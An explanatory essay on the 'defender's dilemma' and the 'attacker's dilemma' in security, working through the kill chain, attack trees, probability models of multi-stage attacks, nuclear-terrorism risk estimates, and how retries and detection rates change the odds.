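# Who must win every round: repeated attempts and many-stage operations in attack and defence

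## Two opposite claims about attack and defence

Security specialists use two sayings about attackers and defenders that seem to contradict each other. The defender's dilemma is the claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must stop every attempt. The attacker's dilemma is the claim that an attacker must get through every stage of an operation undetected, while the defender needs to catch them only once. People cite one or the other to argue that one side has the advantage in contests between terrorists and bodyguards, hackers and companies, or AI systems and the people who try to control them.

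### From Brighton to computer security

The best-known wording of the defender's dilemma comes from a statement that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) addressed to the British Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, after a bombing. Early on 12 October 1984, an IRA time bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Thatcher was staying for her party's conference. The bombers had put it under a bath in a room above hers, according to The National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014). It killed five people, but Thatcher escaped unhurt. The IRA's statement later that morning included the line "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always", as printed in the Irish republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016). TheJournal.ie gives the same words.

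The threat was credible because the IRA had a record of trying again. The Financial Times report on the day after the bombing, *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984), appeared beside a list of earlier republican bombings in Britain. Bomb disposal officers had defused some of the devices on the list, but others had exploded. By the newspaper's count, the campaign had killed 85 people and injured 1,385 since 1972. Thatcher also expected more attacks, and within a week she wrote that she suspected the Brighton bomb would be "the first of a series". The police later caught the man who had hidden it, but the IRA could still send someone else.

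By 2002 the idea had a name in computer security. Howard and LeBlanc (2002), in *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual for programmers, headed part of their first chapter "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". The book's contents list, as O'Reilly prints it, divides the idea into four principles:

- The defender has to protect every point, and the attacker picks the weakest.
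- The defender can prepare only for attacks that are already known, and the attacker can look for flaws nobody has found.
- The defender must stay alert all the time, and the attacker chooses the moment.
- The defender has to keep to the rules, and the attacker does not.

The IRA's threat was about repetition over time. Howard and LeBlanc added that a program has many points of entry and that an attacker needs only one weak one. The IEEE's review of *Writing Secure Code* criticised their list of principles, citing the one about known attacks as an example of what happens when engineers work without a "design basis", a stated set of conditions that a system must withstand.

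For *The Defender's Dilemma* (2015), a study for the American research institute RAND, Libicki, Ablon and Webb interviewed 18 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organisation's computer security. The officers felt that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. This is evidence of opinion, and Libicki and colleagues note that organisations can only guess at the losses their security measures have prevented. They also distinguish between kinds of attacker, which the saying does not. Most hackers weigh effort against gain and may leave a hard target alone, but a state intelligence service determined to get into one particular system will not, so the system has to be close to impenetrable to keep it out.

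### The intruder's dilemma and the kill chain

Richard Bejtlich, who teaches and writes about intrusion detection, had by 2009 argued twice with members of the security mailing list Daily Dave who, in his view, saw only the defender's side of the problem. His *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) summarised the dispute in two slides. The first described the defender's dilemma, in which an intruder who exploits one victim can compromise the whole enterprise. The second described what he called the intruder's dilemma, in which an intruder leaves many traces and a defender who detects any one of them can start to respond. An intrusion that spreads to more machines leaves more traces, so someone is more likely to notice a larger incident.

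Bejtlich acknowledged that detection depends on how much of the network the defender can see, which the security team often can't control because other departments own the computers. A company that keeps no logs gains nothing from the intruder's dilemma, however many traces the intruder leaves. Bejtlich recommended the argument partly to help security teams get the access they lacked. He also conceded that in most organisations an intruder with a foothold can quickly take over the rest.

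Two years later three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin gave the reply a structure. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from American military targeting doctrine, where it names the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. The word "chain" fits because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

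1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses targets and researches them, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) with a program for remote access, and packs both into a file such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the target, most often as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB stick.
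4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which lets the attacker stay inside.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server on the internet, and through it the attacker can operate the machine by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, usually copying data and sending it out.

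An attacker who completes six of these stages has still stolen nothing. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain", and that persistent attackers therefore have no inherent advantage, "contrary to conventional wisdom". By a mitigation they mean a defence that makes a stage fail, and they scored it separately from detection, which doesn't break the chain. At the exploitation stage, for instance, a monitoring program may detect the exploit without stopping it, whereas a patch stops the exploit by removing the flaw it relies on.

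Their main example is three emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The first, on 3 March, went to five employees and appeared to be about an aerospace conference. Its PDF attachment exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had disclosed but not yet patched. Analysts caught the email and recorded everything they could find about it, including the encryption method and the backdoor inside. The second came a day later with a new subject and attachment but the same sender, exploit and backdoor, and the defenders blocked it.

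The third attempt, on 23 March, looked different. It had a new sender, promised pictures of celebrities without makeup, and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft did not yet know about and so had not patched. But the attackers had connected to their mail service from the same internet address as on 4 March, and they had kept the old backdoor. The defenders recognised the overlap and stopped the intrusion at delivery.

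This is a single case from Lockheed Martin's own files, which could not include intrusions the company never noticed. But it shows that an attacker can have an exploit the defender cannot stop and still fail, because the exploit is only one of seven stages. Hutchins and colleagues also concluded that defenders learn what to look for from repeated attempts, which bears on the separate question of what an attacker loses when a step fails.

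David Bianco, a security engineer at the American retailer Target, later directly inverted the old saying. In *Five Lies and a Truth*, Bianco (2021) argued that the defender's dilemma covers only a small part of an attack, the initial point of entry. An exploit for an unknown flaw gives the attacker a foothold, but the defender can still detect the intruder during the rest of the attack. He replaced the defender's dilemma with the attacker's dilemma: "Attackers have to get it right through the entire attack." In the 2022 version, he explicitly tied this to the Lockheed Martin kill chain.

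Dragos' *The Myth of the Adversary Advantage* agrees that one alert is enough for the defender, provided it comes before the final stage, when the attacker steals data or causes damage. Dragos sells security monitoring for industrial plants, and the firms that have published Bianco's later work and similar arguments also sell detection tools. Their commercial interest does not make the reasoning wrong, since an attacker does have to complete the chain. However, the existence of seven stages does not show how often real defenders notice an attack in time.

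Bianco himself came to stress time as the weak point. His *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* holds that an attacker who uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) must still get through the whole chain undetected. But such agents can run the chain in minutes, where human attackers took days or weeks, so an alert that an analyst reads the next morning may come too late.

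### How both claims can be true

To distinguish the terms, suppose a burglar wants jewellery and knows of a street where every house has a safe. To rob a house, the burglar must get in, find the safe, open it and leave unseen.

An attempt is one complete try to reach the objective, here one visit to one house. If the burglar fails and comes back to the same house a week later, that is a second attempt. An attempt is also called a round when it includes the other side's response, such as a new lock the owner fits during that week.

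A stage is a step within an attempt that must succeed before the next can begin. This burglary has four stages. The burglar cannot open a safe he has not found, and he gains nothing from opening it if the police are waiting at the gate.

A path is one sequence of stages that leads to the objective. The burglar might force the back door and search the study, or climb over the garage roof and start with the bedroom. Most houses and almost all computer networks have several paths.

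Detection means that a person or device registers the attempt. It is effective only if a response follows early enough to end the attempt. A neighbour who sees the burglar climb in and calls the police has detected him effectively if the police arrive while he is still working on the safe. A camera that records him has also detected him, but not effectively if the owner watches the recording only after the jewellery has been stolen. An attempt can also end without detection if the safe is too strong.

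In these terms, the two sayings are compatible. The defender's dilemma is about attempts and paths, since the burglar can try one house after another and choose the easiest way into each. The attacker's dilemma is about the stages within one attempt. On any given night, the burglar must complete all four steps, and he gets nothing if he fails at any of them.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the phrase "right every time", which wrongly suggests that the defender must win at every stage. The defender needs to be right only once in each attempt. An owner whose back door gives way and whose safe is easy to find still defeats the burglar if the safe holds. The attacker succeeds if at least one attempt gets through all its stages, which is equivalent to saying that the defender succeeds if every attempt fails at some stage.

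The Brighton bombing fits both claims. The bomber hid the device 24 days before it exploded, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. During those weeks a guest, a cleaner or a police search might have ended the operation, but nobody found the bomb. The explosion failed to kill its main target. The IRA needed luck many times within that one attempt, but its boast of needing luck only once was true of the series of attempts it meant to continue.

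It also matters whose losses count. A householder worries about one house, and most of the burglar's attempts fall on somebody else, but the chief of police is responsible for the whole street. A company is like the chief of police, because an attacker can try each employee in turn and any one employee's mistake may let the attacker in. Bejtlich described this situation on his first slide.

The critics refute a narrower version of the defender's dilemma, in which the attacker wins as soon as they get into the network. Bianco is right that this version leaves out most of the attack, but it is nearly true of the kind of network Bejtlich conceded was common, where the stages after entry are easy and nobody is watching them. The criticism does not refute the version about repeated attempts, which Bianco also relies on. In the essay where he argues that the attacker's dilemma still holds despite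 AI, he writes that an attacker whose AI fails 95% of the time still succeeds, because another try costs almost nothing.

Defenders can also change how many paths there are. Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, recommends choke points. A company whose staff use dozens of online services can route every login through a single sign-on system that requires a second proof of identity and flags unusual behaviour. An attacker can still choose among dozens of targets, but the paths to them now share a stage that the defender can concentrate on guarding. How much this stage helps the defender depends on the number of attempts and the odds at each step, which the two sayings leave out.

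## How attempts and stages combine

Suppose the burglar has an even chance of getting through each of his four stages. He gets through all four on one night in 16, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. But if he tries every night with the same odds, he will more likely than not have succeeded at least once by the eleventh night.

### The joint formula

The same reasoning works for any number of stages and attempts. Let p be the attacker's chance of passing each stage, k the number of stages in an attempt, and n the number of attempts.

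1. The attacker passes all k stages of one attempt with probability p^k.
2. One attempt therefore fails with probability 1 − p^k.
3. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p^k)^n.
4. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p^k)^n.

Steps 1 and 3 multiply probabilities, which in this simple form is correct only if the outcome of one stage or attempt does not change the odds of another (independence). The formula also assumes that every stage has the same odds and that each new attempt starts from the first stage. An attacker who can retry only the stage that failed is much more likely to succeed.

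For an operation with ten stages, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for at least an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 710 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 115 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 25 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 2 |

The odds per stage matter more than the number of attempts because they are multiplied together across all ten stages, while the number of attempts is multiplied in only once. As long as success is rare, the chance of at least one success is close to n × p^k, where n is the number of attempts, p the chance of passing each stage and k the number of stages. Doubling the attempts therefore roughly doubles the chance of success. Raising the odds per stage from 50% to 53.6% does the same, and raising them to 60% has about the same effect as making six times as many attempts.

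This sensitivity also helps the defender. A defender who stops the attacker one time in ten at each stage still stops 65% of ten-stage attempts, and one who does so two times in ten stops 89%. Extra stages help much less if they are easy for the attacker. Adding an eleventh stage halves the overall chance of success for an attacker with even odds at each stage, but only lowers it from 34.9% to 31.4% for an attacker with a 90% chance at each. The second attacker would have to face 66 stages to be as unlikely to succeed as the first is with ten. The seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain would stop 99% of attempts if the attacker had even odds at each stage, but only about half if the attacker had a 90% chance at each.

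Real stages differ in difficulty, so the chance of passing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities rather than p^k. If an attacker has a 99% chance of passing each of nine stages and a 1% chance of passing the tenth, the chance of passing all ten is about 0.9%, so nearly all the protection comes from the one hard stage.

Which of the two dilemmas better describes a contest depends on how n compares with 1/p^k, the average number of attempts per success. With ten stages and even odds at each, that average is 1,024. An attacker who can make only ten attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the length of the chain is his main problem. An attacker who can make 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. One who makes 1,024 has a 63% chance, because he will get one success on average but may get several or none.

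### Attack trees and the OR-of-ANDs model

The formula treats every attempt as a run through the same chain, but most targets can be reached by many paths. Security engineers draw these paths as trees. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, traces them to a "threat tree" that Weiss proposed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained the method to a wide audience of programmers in *Attack Trees* (1999).

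The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the ways to reach it branch out below. In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they meet in what Schneier calls an OR node. Steps that are all required meet in an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

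The analyst then gives each of the lowest branches a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its branches, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker's cost rises only to $60,000, because another attack, presumably hiring thugs to threaten that person, is now the cheapest.

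Schneier mentions that the values can also be probabilities of success but does not work out an example. At an AND node the probabilities multiply, as they do for the stages of an attempt. The value of an OR node depends on how many branches the attacker can try. If four branches each have a 20% chance of success, an attacker with time for only one has that 20% chance, while one who can try all four has a 59% chance.

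In June 2026 an industry association for cloud computing applied the same structure to company networks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls it "OR-of-ANDs": the attacker needs any one path, and on that path has to get past every layer of defence. Its formula is:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏paths (1 − ∏layers b)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply all the terms together", and b is the chance of getting past a given layer. This is the joint formula with paths in place of attempts and odds that may differ between layers. In the paper's example, each path has three layers, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each one. The chance of success on one path is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, about 9.5%.

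A second example in the paper has two paths to a company's data on Amazon's cloud service. One runs through the main database, which is protected by a patch, a separated network and encryption. The other starts with a deceptive email to a developer whose home computer stores the passwords. On this second path, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the email filter, a 5% chance of getting past the computer's own protection and a 90% chance of obtaining the stored passwords. Together these make 0.045%, or about one in 2,200. Cloud Security Alliance gives the database path a chance of one in a billion, although its own figures multiply to one in ten billion. Either way, almost all the risk comes from the developer's computer, so more encryption on the database would barely reduce the total risk.

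The paper describes its numbers as "plausible scaling factors grounded in practitioner experience, not empirical measurements". It compares the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors that are mostly guesses. This caution is necessary because the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of a breach is 9.5%. At 20% it rises to 55%, and at 5% it falls to about 1%.

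The 9.5% also depends on the attacker trying all 100 paths. An attacker who gets one try and picks a path blindly has a 0.1% chance. The Cloud Security Alliance replies that attackers do not pick blindly, since automated tools can survey thousands of targets in seconds and find the weak ones. That is a good reason to expect attackers to find the developer's computer in the second example, but surveying does not help them in the first, where all the paths are equally strong and their only advantage is the number of tries. The claim that the structure itself favours attackers is therefore too general. It holds where trying a path takes little effort, or where some paths are much weaker than the rest and the attacker can tell which.

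The paper's main advice is to reduce the number of paths, for example by splitting a network into zones. A network of 100 machines that can all contact one another has 4,950 direct connections. Splitting it into ten zones of ten machines, with a single link between each pair of zones, leaves 495. The reduction lasts only if somebody keeps checking the connections, because staff make exceptions and forget them, so a path that looks closed on the network diagram may still be open.

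Decoys, such as a fake database that no employee has a reason to open, do little to slow an attacker but are useful for detection. If a fifth of the machines on a network are decoys, an attacker choosing at random needs only 1.25 tries on average to hit a real one. But an attacker who has to open ten machines to reach the goal, and can't tell which are fake, has only about an 11% chance of avoiding every decoy.

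### Shared failures and shared controls

All these figures assume independence. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time let an attacker through in one case in 1,000 if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single cause defeats all three at once. An attacker might steal an administrator's password that switches off every layer, or find a flaw in software that all of them use. The attacker's chance of getting through becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

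Adding more layers of the same kind barely lowers the risk. A fourth layer would have cut the chance of every layer failing independently from 0.1% to 0.01%, but if the same cause defeats it too, the total risk stays just above 2%. To reduce it further, the defender has to remove the shared cause or add a layer that doesn't depend on it. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that layers often share weaknesses, yet concludes that "the multiplicative structure mostly holds". That is true of weak defences, where a shared failure adds little to an already large risk, but not of strong ones, because the less likely the layers are to fail independently, the more likely it is that a successful attacker used a shared weakness.

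The effect of a shared cause also depends on how many paths it reaches. If each of the 100 paths has its own separate 2% chance of a failure shared by its layers, the chance that at least one path succeeds rises from 9.5% to 88%. If a single cause with the same 2% chance opens either all 100 paths or none, the total is only about 11%. Dependence between the layers of one path therefore helps the attacker, but dependence between paths makes at least one success less likely than it would be with 100 separate chances, even though a common cause opens every path when it occurs.

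The same applies to repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker has one method, which works only if the target has a certain flaw, and one target in ten has it. The first attempt succeeds if the target has the flaw, and otherwise every attempt fails. The attacker's chance of success therefore stays at 10% however many attempts they make, whereas with independent attempts at 10% each, success would be nearly certain after 50. Applying the defender's dilemma to a long series of attempts therefore requires checking whether the later attempts add new chances of success.

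A choke point makes the paths dependent in a way that helps the defender. In the example with 100 paths, suppose that all of them also go through a single login check that stops the attacker 90% of the time. The chance of a breach falls from 9.5% to just under 1%. Without the check, the defender would have to close about 90 paths to achieve the same reduction. The check also limits the attacker's overall chance to 10%, however many paths lie behind it, unless the attacker can keep retrying the check.

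The Cloud Security Alliance also lists sessions that expire quickly and filters on data leaving a network as controls of this kind. They work best in addition to the separate layers. If the company in the example kept the login check but dropped the three layers behind it, its risk would be 10%, slightly higher than before it installed the check.

### Multiplying the stages of a nuclear plot

Researchers have used the same arithmetic to ask whether terrorists could explode a nuclear bomb. Their answers differ enormously, so the question is a useful test of how far to trust a probability multiplied across many stages.

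In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), Michael Levi argued for a defence with many layers rather than one that relies only on guarding nuclear material. William Potter, in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, summarised the book's premise, which is the attacker's dilemma applied to a nuclear plot. Levi's "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism" is that what can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong. Even a border check that misses many shipments adds to the risk the terrorists already face from informers, faulty material and workshop accidents.

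The political scientist John Mueller quantified this idea in 2010, in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He counted 20 obstacles on the route that most experts consider the most plausible, in which a group builds a bomb from stolen material. He was answering people who say that overcoming each obstacle is "not impossible". The group would have to bribe insiders at a nuclear site without any of them betraying it, and carry the material across borders, probably with security forces in pursuit. It would have to set up a machine shop and recruit skilled scientists whose absence from home nobody reports. Then it would have to build a working bomb weighing a ton or more, smuggle it into the target country and set it off.

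Mueller first gave the terrorists a 50% chance at each obstacle, which he considered far too generous. Their chance of getting past all 20 would then be 0.5^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each obstacle, which he thought somewhat more realistic, the plot would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

Four years earlier Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, had built a model with the same structure and reached a very different result. Bunn, a researcher at Harvard, divided an attempt into three stages: acquiring a bomb or the material for one, turning it into a weapon that works, and delivering and detonating it. For the first stage he allowed four routes. He supposed that a group picks one of them for each attempt, with these illustrative values:

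| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of acquisition. Bunn put the chance of making a working weapon at 40% and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70%, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. He then assumed two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year. Together they make 0.6 attempts a year on average, so the risk of a successful attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

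Bunn puts the terrorists' chance of success per attempt at one in 18 (5.6%), while the more generous of Mueller's estimates is one in a million. The gap comes from the number of stages. Bunn's odds at each of his three stages average about 38% (the cube root of 5.6%), which is lower than the 50% Mueller allowed at each of his 20 obstacles. To reach Bunn's result with 20 obstacles, the terrorists would need an 87% chance at each.

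The number of stages, however, depends on who divides the task. Bunn treats making a weapon as one stage and gives it a 40% chance of success. Another analyst might split the same work into eight stages, such as finding premises, recruiting a metalworker and obtaining a blueprint, and give each a 50% chance. The result would be 0.4%, a hundred times lower for the same work. To match Bunn's 40%, the eight stages would have to average 89%. Somebody who lists many small steps therefore has to raise the odds of each. Mueller may be right that the task is as hard as his total implies, but his ability to list 20 obstacles is not evidence for it.

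The probability of success at each stage must also be conditional, meaning that it applies to a group that has already passed all the earlier stages. Downes and Hobbs (2017) note in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that multiplying probabilities along a sequence of events relies on this. A group that has bribed guards and moved uranium across two borders undetected is probably richer and more disciplined than most, so it is more likely to pass the later stages.

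A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1 group in 100 is highly competent and passes any obstacle 90% of the time, while the other 99 pass only 30% of the time. The average chance of passing one obstacle is then 30.6%, and raising that to the 20th power gives about a one in 19 billion chance of passing 20. But the competent group passes all 20 obstacles 12% of the time, so the true chance for a group picked at random is about one in 820. The first calculation is too low because it uses the average for all groups at every stage, even though almost all the groups that reach the later stages are competent.

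Conditional odds can also be worse for the attacker than the simple ones, because a successful theft may set off a search that makes the next border harder to cross. Mueller's account does include pursuit after a theft, but it lacks an argument that 50%, or one in three, is still the right figure at the fifteenth obstacle for a group that has already overcome fourteen.

Mueller's calculation covers a single route, and any other route adds to the total probability. He judged the others even less promising. A state that gave terrorists a bomb would risk discovery, or an explosion at a target it had not approved, and a stolen bomb might have a device that destroys it if anyone tampers with it. If he is right, omitting these routes hardly matters, because ten routes at one in a million each would still total only one in 100,000. But a single much easier route would overturn the estimate. Potter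 thought Levi had overlooked such a route in the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Russian and American arsenals. These weapons are small and portable, and some older models have no electronic locks. Bunn also pointed out that some research reactors with bomb-grade uranium had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

Bunn assumes that terrorists choose one of four routes to acquiring material in each attempt. If a group could try all four within one attempt, its chance of acquiring material would rise from 20% to 57%, and its chance of a successful attack would rise from 5.6% to 16%.

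Downes and Hobbs make the more basic complaint that engineers developed this kind of calculation for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at steady rates, whereas terrorists change their plans in response to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed a similar number of civilians. A fixed list of stages with fixed odds leaves out this adaptation. For the same reason, the analyst has to enter the chance that a group will choose the black market, although the model ought to explain the group's choices.

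They conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", one with so little data behind it that no number is meaningful, and cite estimates of the yearly probability from one in three billion to more than one in two. Part of that spread comes from mixing units, since Mueller gave his figure per attempt and the political scientist Graham Allison gave his, at the high end, for a decade. But a huge gap remains when the units match. At Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade, Mueller's one in a million becomes one in 175,000 over ten years, compared with Bunn's 29%.

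People who worry most about nuclear terrorism usually stress repetition. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the American National Defense University, printed a version of this argument that draws on the investor Warren Buffett, who barred his companies from insuring against nuclear terrorism. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year for 50 years, the chance of at least one attack is 99.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the risk being 10% and staying there for all 50 years. Each year without an attack is some evidence that the risk was lower than 10%.

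The absence of an attack is weak evidence when the supposed risk is small. No terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. If his illustrative risk of 3.4% a year had been right throughout, the chance of that would have been about 50%, so the record is consistent with his numbers as well as Mueller's. Bunn wrote that nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and offered the model to make assumptions explicit and to compare policies. It is still useful for those purposes. It shows, for instance, that insider theft contributes almost half of the acquisition risk under his assumptions, and that his dispute with Mueller is mostly about how many separate things can go wrong.

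### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and on errors in reasoning, gave the name "multiple stage fallacy" to the practice of listing many stages that an outcome requires, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying the probabilities, and presenting the tiny result as a discovery about the world. This method can make almost any event look improbable, including events that have already happened.

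Yudkowsky blamed several habits. People do not raise the probabilities of later stages to reflect success at the earlier ones. They are reluctant to write 98% or 99%, even for steps that nearly always succeed, because such numbers look overconfident. They also leave out other ways the outcome could happen. Each of these errors lowers the estimate, and they can accumulate as the list of stages grows. Twenty stages that each deserve 98% give a 67% chance that all succeed, but a cautious analyst who writes 80% for each gets about 1%.

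His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Donald Trump no better than about an even chance at each, which put his overall chances at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. The stages were far from independent. A candidate who is still leading after months of scrutiny and several early votes has shown that his support is solid, so his odds for the remaining stages should rise.

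One case is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do happen, and Yudkowsky chose the example after the result was known. The name is also misleading, because multiplying the probabilities of stages is not a fallacy. If each probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages and the list of routes is complete, the product is right, however small. An attacker who must pass ten difficult stages is unlikely to pass them all. Someone who dismisses that conclusion by naming the fallacy has not shown which of the ten probabilities is wrong.

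There is evidence that people who don't calculate the odds tend to underestimate both how much a long chain of steps hinders an attacker and how much repeated tries help. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles. Most chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red, which has a 50% chance. They also preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

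The mistake Yudkowsky described can also be made in reverse. Someone who lists 100 ways a disaster could happen, and gives each a 1% chance because zero seems rash, gets a 63% chance of disaster. The 100 equal paths in the OR-of-ANDs example are open to this objection, just as Mueller's 20 equal obstacles are open to Yudkowsky's. In both cases, the result depends mostly on the length of the list.

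Multiplying guesses for each stage gives a more credible result if it agrees with a separate estimate for the whole operation. For common crimes, that second estimate can come from experience. Potter reports that Levi drew on figures from the American Drug Enforcement Administration, which put the chance that cocaine leaving South America for the United States would arrive at between 35% and 70%. The range is wide because nobody can count the shipments that officials never notice. But the estimate covers the whole journey, so it already includes how success at one stage affects the next, and dividing the journey into more steps does not change it.

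## What a failed step costs the attacker

An attacker with a 50% chance of passing each of ten stages completes about one attempt in 1,000. That figure holds only if a single failure ends the attempt, and many failures do not. A burglar who fails to pick a lock can try again, and so can an intruder who guesses a password wrongly, unless the system locks the account.

### Restart, free retry and retry under detection

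If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, as the joint formula assumes, most of the 1,024 attempts per success end at the first or second stage. The attacker therefore makes about 2,046 tries at individual stages for each success.

Now suppose that the attacker can repeat a failed stage and keep all earlier progress. Each stage takes two tries on average, so all ten take about 20. This is 100 times less work than before, though each stage is just as hard. An eleventh stage would add only about two tries, whereas it would double the work of an attacker who has to restart after each failure.

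Most real attackers are somewhere in between. They can retry, but each failure may give them away. Let p be the chance that one try at a stage succeeds, and let d be the chance that the defender catches a failed try and ends the attempt. The attacker's chance of eventually passing the stage, r, then follows in four steps:

1. The next try succeeds with probability p, and the attacker passes.
2. With probability (1 − p)d the try fails and the defender catches it, which ends the attempt.
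3. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) the try fails and nobody catches it. The attacker is back at the start of the stage and again has the chance r of passing it.
4. Therefore r = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)r, and solving for r gives r = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The stage ends only when an attempt succeeds or a failed attempt is caught, and r is the share of these endings that are successes. Uncaught failures delay the attacker but don't affect r.

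For ten stages and a 50% chance of success at each try, the results are:

| Chance that the defender catches a failed try (d) | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing all ten | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 39% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.7% | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |

The attacker's dilemma therefore depends on d, the chance that the defender catches a failed step. If the defender catches every failure, the attacker completes all ten stages with probability p^k. If the defender catches one in ten, the same stages stop only about three attempts in five. Anyone who concludes from the number of stages in a kill chain that the attacker is at a disadvantage is implicitly assuming a high d.

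A defender can catch more failures instead of making the stages harder. If the defender catches one failure in ten (d = 0.1), cutting the attacker's chance of success per try from 50% to 25% lowers the chance of passing all ten stages from 39% to 7%. Leaving the stages as they are and catching three failures in ten has exactly the same effect.

Atkinson and Kress (2023), operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, built a model with the same form in *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*. They treat each layer of a network as a race, and the attacker has to win every one. The attacker breaks through at an average rate μ and the defender detects the attack at an average rate λ, so the attacker wins each race with probability μ / (μ + λ). An attacker who breaks through ten times as fast as the defender detects has a 91% chance of winning each race and, again, a 39%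 chance of getting through ten layers. Because only the ratio of the two rates matters, doubling the attacker's speed helps the attacker as much as halving the detection rate.

The model assumes that detection is no more likely in the tenth hour than in the first, and that detection ends the attack at once. Atkinson and Kress had no data for setting the rates, which they say are typically classified. Their result shows how speed and detection trade off, but it cannot show who usually wins.

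The retry formula also leaves out the traces of successful steps, which were part of Bejtlich's case for the intruder's dilemma. If the defender catches one successful step in ten as well as one failure in ten, the attacker's chance of completing ten stages falls from 39% to 13%. Detecting successful steps matters most against intruders who seldom fail. According to the *2026 Global Threat Report* by CrowdStrike, an American security company, 82% of the company's detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, up from 51% in 2020. Intruders increasingly log in with real accounts and use the same tools as the victim's administrators. A stolen password usually works the first time, so the defender has no failed attempt to notice and has to recognise a successful login as hostile.

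### From an alert to effective detection

Blocking a step does not always end the attempt. CrowdStrike describes an intrusion at an American law firm in 2025 by a criminal group it calls Chatty Spider. The intruder talked an employee into granting remote access to a workstation, and 2 minutes 44 seconds later started a program to copy files out. The firewall blocked the connection. Ten seconds later the intruder opened Google Drive, and about a minute after that began moving files there instead.

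The firewall blocked the step, but this delayed the intruder by only ten seconds. CrowdStrike's monitoring team noticed the activity before the theft was complete, although some files may already have been stolen. CrowdStrike chose this case to advertise its service, so we can't use it to estimate how often monitoring stops a theft in time. It does show that, within one attempt, an intruder can retry a failed step almost immediately and still be detected before finishing.

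A high d therefore requires effective detection, and whether a response comes early enough depends on what the attacker wants. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on the British security company's own cases, includes some in which defenders stopped ransomware groups from encrypting a victim's data, but only after the groups had copied it. The groups could still use the stolen data for blackmail.

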